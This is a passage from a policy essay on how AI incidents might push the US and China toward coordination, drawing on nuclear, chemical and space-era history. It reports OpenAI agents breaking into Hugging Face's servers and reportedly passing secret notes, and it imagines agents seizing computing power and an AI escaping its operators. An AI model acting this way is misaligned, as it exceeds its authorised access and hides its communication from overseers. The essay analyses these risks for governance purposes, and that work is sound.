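Mythos is probably why the Americans put AI safety on the agenda in April, while the summits and trade talks gave them a convenient way to pursue it. Without Mythos, the two presidents would still have met and might have agreed to a general dialogue on AI. An incident channel by September seems less likely, though the July hack might have prompted one on its own.

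This judgement rests on dates and public remarks, which can mislead. India's 1974 test seemed to have prompted the nuclear suppliers' talks until the archives showed that American officials had drafted a plan eight weeks before the test. The Treasury may have had a similar paper on AI before 7 April 2026, in which case Mythos may only have drawn attention to it.

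## Which AI events might bring the two powers to coordinate

Mythos was an American model, so Beijing had reason to see it as a gain for its rival as well as a danger. Other AI events could look quite different from the two capitals. The historical cases suggest five conditions that make it more likely that rivals will coordinate after a shock:

- *Neither rival looks like the author.* India's 1974 test and South Africa's test site in 1977 let Washington and Moscow talk without either admitting fault. COVID-19 led to accusations.
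- *Both are exposed.* After Chernobyl, every government could imagine needing a warning. In 1963, the prospect of a Chinese bomb worried Washington far more than it appeared to worry Moscow, and Khrushchev refused to act.
- *Investigators can establish the cause quickly.* Swedish monitors exposed Chernobyl within about two days. People argued about the anthrax letters and the origin of COVID-19 for years.
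- *The two together control something the source needs.* Exporters could withhold nuclear technology from India and South Africa, but neither superpower had that kind of hold over China by 1963.
- *A modest measure is ready.* American officials had planned talks among nuclear exporters eight weeks before India's test, and voluntary reporting guidelines existed before Chernobyl. The biological weapons protocol of 2001 was ready too, but it would have opened sensitive sites to visitors, and Washington rejected it.

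These conditions come from a handful of cases, so the same cases cannot be used to test them. Rivals have sometimes coordinated when one condition was missing. The United States and Russia agreed to remove Syria's chemical weapons even though they blamed different sides for the attack at Ghouta. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee much coordination either. The South African case met them about as well as any, but the United States and the Soviet Union only shared a warning and applied pressure separately.

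### Five events compared

| Event | Apparent author | Who is exposed | Time to find the cause | Joint control over the source | Measure within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals or terrorists cause severe harm with an open-weight model | Outsiders, though the model may be Chinese or American | Both | Weeks or longer | Weak once people have the model | Screening orders for synthetic DNA |
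| A third country or its company shows a dangerous capability | An outsider | Both | None, if the developer announces it | Strong if it needs imported chips | Sharing methods of testing models |
| Someone steals or leaks a frontier model | The rival is the first suspect | The owner first, then both | Possibly months | Weak after the theft | A warning |
| An AI system escapes its operators' control and crosses borders | Depends on who ran it | Both | Days or weeks | Strong while it runs in large data centres | The incident channel |
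| An accident with military AI | Usually one of the two | Both armed forces | Each side has only its own records | Each controls its own weapons | Existing military lines |

The AI event most like India's test would be the appearance of a dangerous capability in a third country. Suppose a company there shows that its model can break into well-defended networks. Washington and Beijing both have networks to protect, and neither is responsible for the company. The company would probably depend on American-designed chips or build on a Chinese open-weight model, so each government might have something to withhold. Coordination would be less likely if the company's home country were an American ally, since Beijing might suspect Washington of helping. Governments can also be less alarmed by a capability when they sympathize with the country that has it. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?*,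 many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they support its cause against Russia.

An attack by criminals or terrorists would give both governments a common enemy. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, lists crippling cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the threats such groups could pose to both countries in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). But the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so investigators might well trace the attack to one of them. Its developer would then be in the position of the West German firms implicated in supplying Iraq, except that export licensing could not recall a model whose weights were already public.

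A better place for controls may be outside AI. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the two countries might first agree to screen synthetic DNA. Companies make it to order and can refuse a sale, as chemical exporters can. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) suggests research on digital fingerprints, which would speed up the search for an attack's cause by showing which model the attacker had used.

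The theft of a frontier model is less likely to bring the two powers to coordinate, even if the thief is a criminal gang. American agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, so Washington would suspect China first. To ask Beijing for help, it would have to reveal what it had lost and how. The stolen model would endanger China too, but Beijing might also want a copy. Britain had a similar worry about Moscow when it asked other countries to help block Pakistan's centrifuge purchases.

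An AI system that has escaped its operators' control needs computers to run on. American and Chinese companies run many of the world's large data centres, so the two governments could do a lot to shut the system down if they acted together. The system would also leave traces on its victims' networks, much as fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden. But if an American or Chinese company had been running the system, the other government would first have to believe that the escape was an accident.

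Military accidents meet the fewest conditions. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Both sides would see the effect, such as a damaged ship, but they might disagree about whether an officer or software had initiated it. The records that could settle the question would also show how the weapon works. Rivals can still agree on rules of conduct, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 after dangerous encounters between their ships. Limits on the weapons are much less likely. Werbach doubts that either power will give up AI's offensive uses. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led work on AI policy toward China in the Biden White House, calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", the only military capability where both powers would forgo AI's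 advantages.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a logistics company in a third country modifies a Chinese open-weight model and runs several hundred copies as autonomous agents in an American company's data centre. The agents start breaking into other firms' systems to get more computing power. Payments begin to fail in the United States and China, though nobody intended any harm.

In the first six hours, each government knows only about its own failures. Officials in both capitals suspect criminals first, and then each other. By the end of the first day, each side has found accurate evidence that seems to confirm its suspicion of the other, though that suspicion is wrong. American investigators recognise the Chinese model, while Chinese investigators trace the attack to an American company's computers.

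At this stage, the most useful thing either government could do would be to tell the other that it was under attack too, when the attack began and what kinds of system had failed. It would give up very little by sharing this. The other government could check the details against what it saw on its own networks, though the message would not prove the sender's innocence, since a guilty government could send the same one.

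The message might not reach anyone who could use it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Responsibility is also scattered within each government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight Chinese bodies with a stake in the subject, including the army and two security ministries, but finds none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Officials could spend much of the first day after an alert working out who was allowed to say what.

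On the second and third days, both governments could offer practical help. Washington could ask the American data-centre company to suspend the customer's account. Beijing could ask the model's developer how to recognise modified copies, and tell Chinese data centres to look for them. Neither step would reveal much to the other side. The third country would matter just as much, because its police could visit the logistics company.

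The company whose AI caused an incident might not yet realise that it was responsible, or might not admit it. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible. At that pace, Washington and Beijing would wait twelve days before anyone publicly admitted responsibility.

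Early estimates of the damage would probably be wrong as well. People first believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. At the end of August, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the research institute METR had found about 700, active over six days. A government that had passed on the low figure in good faith could look dishonest seven weeks later. Alerts should therefore mark which facts are provisional, and both sides should expect corrections.

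After a month or two, once a full technical account is available, the two governments could review the incident together. Godek and Elmgren propose such reviews in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, as part of a standing dialogue in which the two sides would also agree on definitions, exchange information regularly and set procedures for alerts. They model it on the two militaries' long-running talks about safety at sea. By the third month, the governments might agree on a deadline for sending alerts and ask data-centre companies to check customers who run large numbers of autonomous agents.

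Older disputes would probably return by the sixth month. Washington would want limits on open-weight models, while Beijing would bring up chip controls and ask why an American company had failed to notice what was running on its machines. The two governments would need to agree before then on anything more ambitious than an alert rule and a customer check.

### How far AI resembles nuclear and chemical supplies

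A check on data-centre customers works much like an export licence, because the seller can refuse. Advanced chips also suit this approach because they are physical goods, a few companies make them, and inspectors can count them. Hatz describes several proposals to control chips the way governments control the material for nuclear bombs. In one, "Chips for Peace", participating countries would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement, alongside an international agency for AI.

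But unlike nuclear technology, which both superpowers could export in 1975, advanced chips come mainly from the United States and its allies, and China is the customer they most want to refuse. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. A chip suppliers' group would therefore look more like the Australia Group, an arrangement among allies, than like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China might accept common rules for selling to third countries, especially as its own chip exports grow, but it has little reason to enforce rules designed to hold it back.

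Downloaded models hardly fit the comparison, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them for almost nothing. The closest parallel is the disease agents on the Australia Group's lists, which a laboratory can also multiply. Algorithms are even harder to control, because employees can carry them out of a company in their heads. One study in Hatz's review concludes, based on Soviet spying on the wartime atomic bomb project, that rival AI teams would stay close behind even if developers adopted security similar to that project's.

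Governments also have less control over the developers. Sullivan notes that competing private companies, not the government, drive AI development in the United States. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, is more hopeful. It counts about two dozen organisations at the frontier in both countries, few enough for governments to deal with individually, whereas earlier trade controls had to reach about 50,000 exporters. This is a good argument for rules on the next frontier model, but a weaker one for rules on last year's models, which thousands of people may already have downloaded and modified.

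The companies that distribute models may be easier to regulate. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* proposes that cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face should host foreign open models only if they pass American safety tests, and that China might adopt a similar system. Determined users would find copies elsewhere, as determined buyers got around the controls on precursors. But running hundreds of copies of a large model takes many chips, so data centres would still have some control over an attack on the scale of July's, though not over a small group that needed only one copy and ran it on its own computers.

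### What the two governments might agree on

The most modest proposal is a regular exchange between specialists. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want officials to compare how they test for a short list of dangers:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- errors that could cripple critical infrastructure.

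They would leave chip controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models out of the talks, so that neither side could withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on other issues. The two governments seem to have followed part of this advice. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September proposal left out chip controls.

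Matt Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would take precautions for its own security, whatever the other did. Sheehan would decide what to share by comparing how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Officials could also judge the other side's promises through detailed discussion, which often shows whether people have thought seriously about a danger.

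The two countries have some common ground for these talks. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from both countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote a warning in a Chinese security standard about models that can deceive people or copy themselves. But both studies used documents from 2024 or earlier, and the two countries may recognize a danger without agreeing on what to do about it.

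Specialists who meet a few times a year would be little help on the first day of an emergency. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, therefore wants a "crisis management mechanism". He also wants the two governments to define red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander replied in July that this was more than the next talks could achieve. Two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, so part of Triolo's idea was more feasible than it had seemed. Red lines will be harder to agree on, because each government would have to say which of its own cyber operations it was willing to stop.

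McGuire wants limits on AI development itself, but thinks China would neither accept nor obey them while it believes it can catch up. He proposes tightening export controls to widen the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing would then have reason to seek limits that also applied to American models, and would fear that stronger American AI would catch any cheating. McGuire rejects waiting for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis, which he considers a gamble on a disaster bad enough to change Beijing's mind. But his own plan is also a gamble, since even a nuclear monopoly, a much bigger lead than McGuire wants, did not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan.

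Other proposals would seek limits sooner. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development at their September talks. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes a pause to strengthen defences whenever a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. The United States would pause first, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models took the lead.

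Chinese distrust is an obstacle to all of this. Sullivan recalls that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which required no inspection, took more than a year to negotiate. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure on its open models as a disguised attempt to make China less competitive.

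Inspection would make the distrust worse. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to examine data centres and their records. In China, they might discover how many advanced chips Chinese companies had obtained despite American controls, and Washington could use that knowledge to close the remaining gaps in those controls. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, and it is worse for the side that is behind.

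American critics worry about the opposite danger, that China would sign and then cheat. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention and favours talking to China without signing formal limits. Until inspectors can check a limit without exposing too much, a shock is most likely to produce technical exchange and a working alert line, which are useful even to a government that expects the other to cheat.

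### Will anyone take the warning?

Some people who worry about AI doubt that a disaster would change much. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. The essayist Gwern adds that the first signs of danger will look amateurish, like a small child making threats, so people will laugh them off. A related problem in engineering is the normalisation of deviance, in which each fault that causes no serious harm makes the next one seem acceptable, and investigators recognise the warnings only after an accident.

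The Hugging Face attack supports some of this. Sceptics dismissed it as marketing, and an article in Lawfare argues that the breach was real but OpenAI used it to its advantage. The article calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that repeats an industry's biggest claims about its products. A company that admits its agents are dangerous is also advertising their power to customers.

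In the game-theoretic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a warning does little to slow a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a disaster that has a 10 percent chance of happening, whoever wins. Each side then expects to lose 10 whether it finishes first or second. If a warning convinces both that the loss would be 200, each expects to lose 20 either way, and winning is as attractive as before. Now suppose each side believes that the risk is 10 percent if it wins but 20 percent if its rival does. Winning then reduces its expected loss by 10 before the warning and by 20 afterwards, so the warning gives it more reason to hurry. But these results assume that somebody will finish the race. In the supplier game, both sides can hold back, and greater harm makes that choice stable.

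*Warning shots*, a reply to people hoping for a warning shot, argues that a catastrophe isn't necessary. Its author has watched concern about AI grow for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. The paper argues that most people do care about the danger but have not been paying attention, so smaller incidents and public statements can be enough. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* is more demanding, and expects a warning to work best if it is sudden, unexpected and vivid, and comes early enough for people to act.

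The sceptics are right that people can draw opposite lessons from the same event, as they did from the July attack. But most of this debate is about public opinion, and coordination between rivals has often needed only a few officials in each government. Kissinger took up the nuclear suppliers' talks without any public campaign, and the seven governments met in secret. Bessent proposed the alert system to He Lifeng in September 2026, while commentators were still arguing over what the July attack meant.

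## How a shock could make the rivalry or the danger worse

The few officials who can arrange cooperation after a shock can also do great damage. They have to act before they know much, and they may blame the wrong country, speed up a race or go to war on weak evidence. Even an agreement can do harm if it shuts other countries out, fails or gives away secrets.

### Misattribution and catalytic war

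During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the two large ones. They called this catalytic war, after the catalyst that starts a chemical reaction and comes out unchanged. For example, a country that secretly exploded a bomb in Moscow could hope that Soviet leaders would blame Washington. Scholars such as Kobe, in *A theory of catalytic war* (1962), tried to analyse the danger systematically.

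The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) pointed out in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that accidents and mischief lead to war only if somebody decides to fight. Leaders are likely to decide in haste if they think the side that strikes first will suffer much less. Suppose a country would lose 60 in a war it started and 100 in a war its rival started. It does better to strike first if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to attack. If it protects its missiles well enough to cut the second loss to 65, that threshold rises to about 92 percent, so it can wait and find out who was responsible. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn likewise warned that a minor accident could start a war if both sides were vulnerable to a first strike (excerpted in Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010).

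In April 1970 the chief Soviet negotiator in the strategic arms talks, Vladimir Semenov, asked for measures against a war that began with a third party's "provocative attack", according to his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*. Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador that a later Soviet note seemed almost to suggest an alliance against countries that committed such acts, according to a State Department record. China was the obvious target, and the United States was not interested.

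In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union settled for two more limited agreements, one to tell each other immediately about nuclear accidents and unidentified objects detected by their warning systems, and one to improve the hotline. The Italian research institute Istituto Affari Internazionali (1972) noted that neither agreement affected the superpowers' weapons. But the agreements gave each side a way to check a suspicion before acting on it.

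James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, thinks AI makes catalytic war more plausible. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), he argues that, for a terrorist group, provoking two nuclear powers is becoming a realistic alternative to getting its own bomb. His Modern War Institute article, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes a fake news story from 2016 in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Johnson also imagines an attacker who hits two rivals at once and leads each to blame the other.

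Hackers tried something similar on a small scale in February 2018, when they disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea using code made to look North Korean. Some analysts blamed North Korea or China before others traced the attack to Russian military intelligence.

Still, no catalytic war has ever happened, and the fake story of 2016 led only to a tweet. A false accusation is more likely to lead to sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack than to war, but either could end cooperation between Washington and Beijing. Johnson recommends better protection for nuclear command systems and stricter checks on launch orders. He doubts that a ban on cyberattacks against those systems would help much, since terrorists would ignore it. The most useful protection is probably the one Schelling identified, the ability to delay responding to an attack without losing much.

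### Racing after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The Kennedy administration continued its build-up anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead.

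After Sputnik, the United States also created NASA, in 1958, and the United Nations set up a committee on the peaceful uses of space. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) offer the American response as a model for AI, because the United States competed hard in space but also led Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites. However, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival organisation with its allies in 1971. Sputnik led to racing within months, but the main agreement between the two powers, the Outer Space Treaty, came almost ten years later, in 1967.

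Sputnik, like DeepSeek's R1, was a rival's achievement, so it shows what can happen when a government treats a shock as a gain for the other side. A shock caused by an outsider could have the same effect if each rival feared the other would copy the new capability first. Hatz describes a model in which races are especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, as American and Chinese AI developers now are. In the same model, spending more on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

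Better information eventually disproved the missile gap, though too late to prevent much of the spending. Quick, independent tests of a new AI model could correct exaggerated fears sooner, but they would not help if the rival really had moved ahead. For that case, Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule, since a Chinese government that feared for its survival might neglect safety or even go to war.

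### The invasion of Iraq

The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought the major powers together at first. The Security Council unanimously ordered every country to cut off terrorists' money, and Russia accepted American bases in Central Asia. But in March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the attacks. France, Germany, Russia and China opposed the invasion.

Congress had made removing Saddam Hussein official American policy in 1998, and several of President Bush's advisers had wanted it for years. Kingdon's policy windows give any ready proposal a chance, including one for war. The September 11 attacks also changed how much evidence American leaders thought they needed. They now argued that waiting for proof of Iraq's weapons was too dangerous, because Iraq might give the weapons to terrorists. In a *Washington Post* poll in August 2003, 69 percent of Americans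 thought it likely that Saddam had been personally involved in the attacks.

To test the accusations about weapons, the Security Council had unanimously demanded in November 2002 that Iraq readmit inspectors. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and the chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said his remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Libya agreed that December to give up its weapons programmes. Supporters of the war credit the invasion with persuading it, but Libya had already been trying for years to get sanctions lifted.

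Inspections can prevent such a war only if the accusing government is willing to wait for them, and it might be even less willing to wait when the accusation involves AI. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any country from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). After a frightening incident, a government might carry out such an attack on a project that had nothing to do with the incident. According to China Books Review, China will also have more reason for sabotage the further behind it believes it is.

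### Exclusion

If two powers control most of the supply of a technology and agree on who may have it, other countries will see them as a cartel. Countries that cannot buy on acceptable terms have a reason to build their own supply, even at a much higher cost. They can then use the technology outside the two powers' rules and sell it to others.

Argentina did much of this. In 1978 the United States passed a law that required buyers of nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. Argentina refused, and lost its American supply of enriched uranium for research reactors. In November 1983 it announced that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium. The head of its atomic energy commission said the work had begun after the American cut-off. Argentina also became a nuclear exporter, and sold Algeria a research reactor in the 1980s. The cut-off gave its military government a strong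 argument for enriching uranium, though the government might have wanted to do so anyway because neighbouring Brazil was developing its own nuclear industry.

European governments had a similar experience with satellites. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch a French–German communications satellite only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and soon took much of the commercial launch business.

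Brundage and Werner see a milder version of this effect in AI, where American chip controls pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of the chips they had, but they conclude that the controls slowed China overall. Exclusion can therefore work for a time, especially when the technology is hard to make. But a US–Chinese arrangement on AI would have to deal with many other countries, and Hatz notes that rule by a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between those states and the rest.

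Guaranteeing supply to countries that accept the rules would give them less reason to get around those rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails for reasons beyond their control. For AI, the two powers could offer other countries incident warnings and help with testing, which would cost much less than giving them frontier models.

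### Weak rules

An agreement that deals with the most visible part of a danger may remove the pressure to deal with the rest. In 1954 fallout from an American nuclear test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and protests against testing spread around the world. The nuclear powers spent years discussing a complete ban but could not agree on inspections. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to a ban that exempted underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it took away much of the public's reason to protest. Both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996, and it has not taken effect.

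Rules without inspection can also hide violations, as the Biological Weapons Convention did while the Soviet Union expanded its programme. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect the same from an agreement with China. They argue that American companies would obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Chinese government would make sure its own companies did not. The United States would also learn less about the systems it had given up, while the violator kept learning about them. Kahn had noted that cheats also have the whole life of an agreement to find ways around it, and that if another government catches them, they can accuse it of inventing the evidence.

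Dodge and Hochberg are right that an unverified limit would probably restrict American companies more than Chinese ones. Their historical example, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars, is less convincing, because other governments knew about the violations and chose not to act. Without the treaty, Germany could have rearmed openly and sooner. Their argument also applies much less to an incident channel, because it doesn't limit anyone's technology.

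A weak first agreement can improve if governments plan for it. The 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals required only a 50 percent cut in the most important ones, but it also required members to review the science at least every four years. In 1990 members agreed to eliminate these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. An AI agreement made in a hurry could include a similar review and state plainly which dangers it does not cover.

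### Leakage

Helping a rival prevent accidents can also help it build better weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when US efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China succeeded and when they failed. According to Hatz, Ding found that the outcome depended mainly on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Engineers can explain the basic idea of an electronic lock for a warhead without revealing much about the warhead. More complex safety systems require the two sides to work closely together, which may expose information each wants to protect.

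On 15 February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after take-off, killing at least six people. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover another launch, so Loral, the satellite's maker, led one and sent the findings to China without an American export licence. US officials concluded that the advice could also help China improve its missiles, and in 2002 Loral agreed to pay a $14 million fine. By then, Congress had tried to stop such leaks by placing commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, which encouraged European companies to build satellites without American parts.

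Suspicion can end useful cooperation even when nobody proves that the cooperation leaked anything. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material in the 1990s, but stopped after Americans accused China of stealing warhead designs. The two governments later opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped hold unofficial talks at the centre in July. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* makes a wider argument against such cooperation, attributing much of the growth of China's nuclear industry to systematic acquisition of foreign technology.

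China Books Review's "Before parity", published soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, similarly argues against early cooperation on AI. It cites China's record of cyber-espionage, including a 2025 campaign in which Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its models. It argues that deeper cooperation should depend on measurable changes in China's conduct. In the meantime, it suggests, Washington could offer some important Chinese companies a chance to test their software with Mythos in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, and a cap would limit the companies' use of the model.

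These conditions might protect Mythos, but they would expose the Chinese companies. American engineers would see weaknesses in the companies' software that American intelligence would like to know about. Beijing would probably refuse for the same reason that Washington would not hand over the model. The two governments could more safely exchange descriptions of what went wrong in an incident and how to recognise a similar one. They would still need to check these descriptions before sending them, because a detailed account of a failure can show how to cause one.

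### Wishing for a shock, or staging one

People who fear AI may be tempted to hope for an accident that frightens governments but lets the world recover, and there are good reasons not to. Nobody can choose the size of an accident, and a larger one need not bring more cooperation, as COVID-19 showed. The victims would suffer whatever their governments did next.

Exaggerating a real incident makes later warnings harder to believe, even if it may look more acceptable. In August 2013, after the sarin attack at Ghouta, the British government asked Parliament to support military action against Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron admitted that the Iraq war had poisoned public opinion, and Parliament voted against him. The chemical attack was real, but many people remembered the false claims about Iraq. Warnings about AI have a similar credibility problem. Johnson (*In the AI age, the world must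 work together*, 2021) complained of a growing gap between what people feared from military AI and what it could do. AI has improved greatly since then, so an exaggerated claim now could discredit true ones.

Staging an incident is worse still. In 1954 Israeli military intelligence had agents plant bombs at American and British sites in Egypt, hoping that Egyptians would be blamed and that Britain would keep its troops at the Suez Canal. Egypt caught the agents and executed two of them. Israel's defence minister resigned, and Britain withdrew its troops anyway. If Washington or Beijing caught the other staging an AI attack, or caught people staging one to bring the two countries together, it would have good reason to doubt every later alert, including real ones.

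People can demonstrate a danger without deceiving anyone. In a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, American government hackers broke into Pentagon networks using widely available tools. The result alarmed officials, and by the end of 1998 the Pentagon had set up a new organisation to defend its networks. AI companies and governments could run similar tests with the system owners' consent, then publish enough of the results for the rival to judge the danger too.

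In 1960 Schelling also thought that serious arms control might come only after an accident or false alarm had taken both superpowers to the brink of war. He called this "crash disarmament". "When arms control is suddenly desired it may not be able to wait", he wrote, so governments should have ideas, equipment and people ready before any such accident. He gave the example of two powers with their forces on high alert. Neither would want to relax first, so they would need a schedule for standing down together, and they would do better if each had already thought about what it could accept.

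Preparing for a crisis is risky because officials may plan for the wrong emergency or have a bad plan ready, as they did over Iraq. Schelling conceded that nobody could design an ideal inspection scheme for a crisis in advance, so he suggested flexible arrangements, such as observers whom either side could invite to see that it was not preparing an attack.

The superpowers later tried out such arrangements without a crisis. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a treaty, signed in 1974, that limited the size of underground tests. The treaty took effect in 1990. Brundage and Werner suggest this experiment as a model for verifying limits on AI. Washington and Beijing could start with something easier by sending a test alert through the new incident channel to see who answers.
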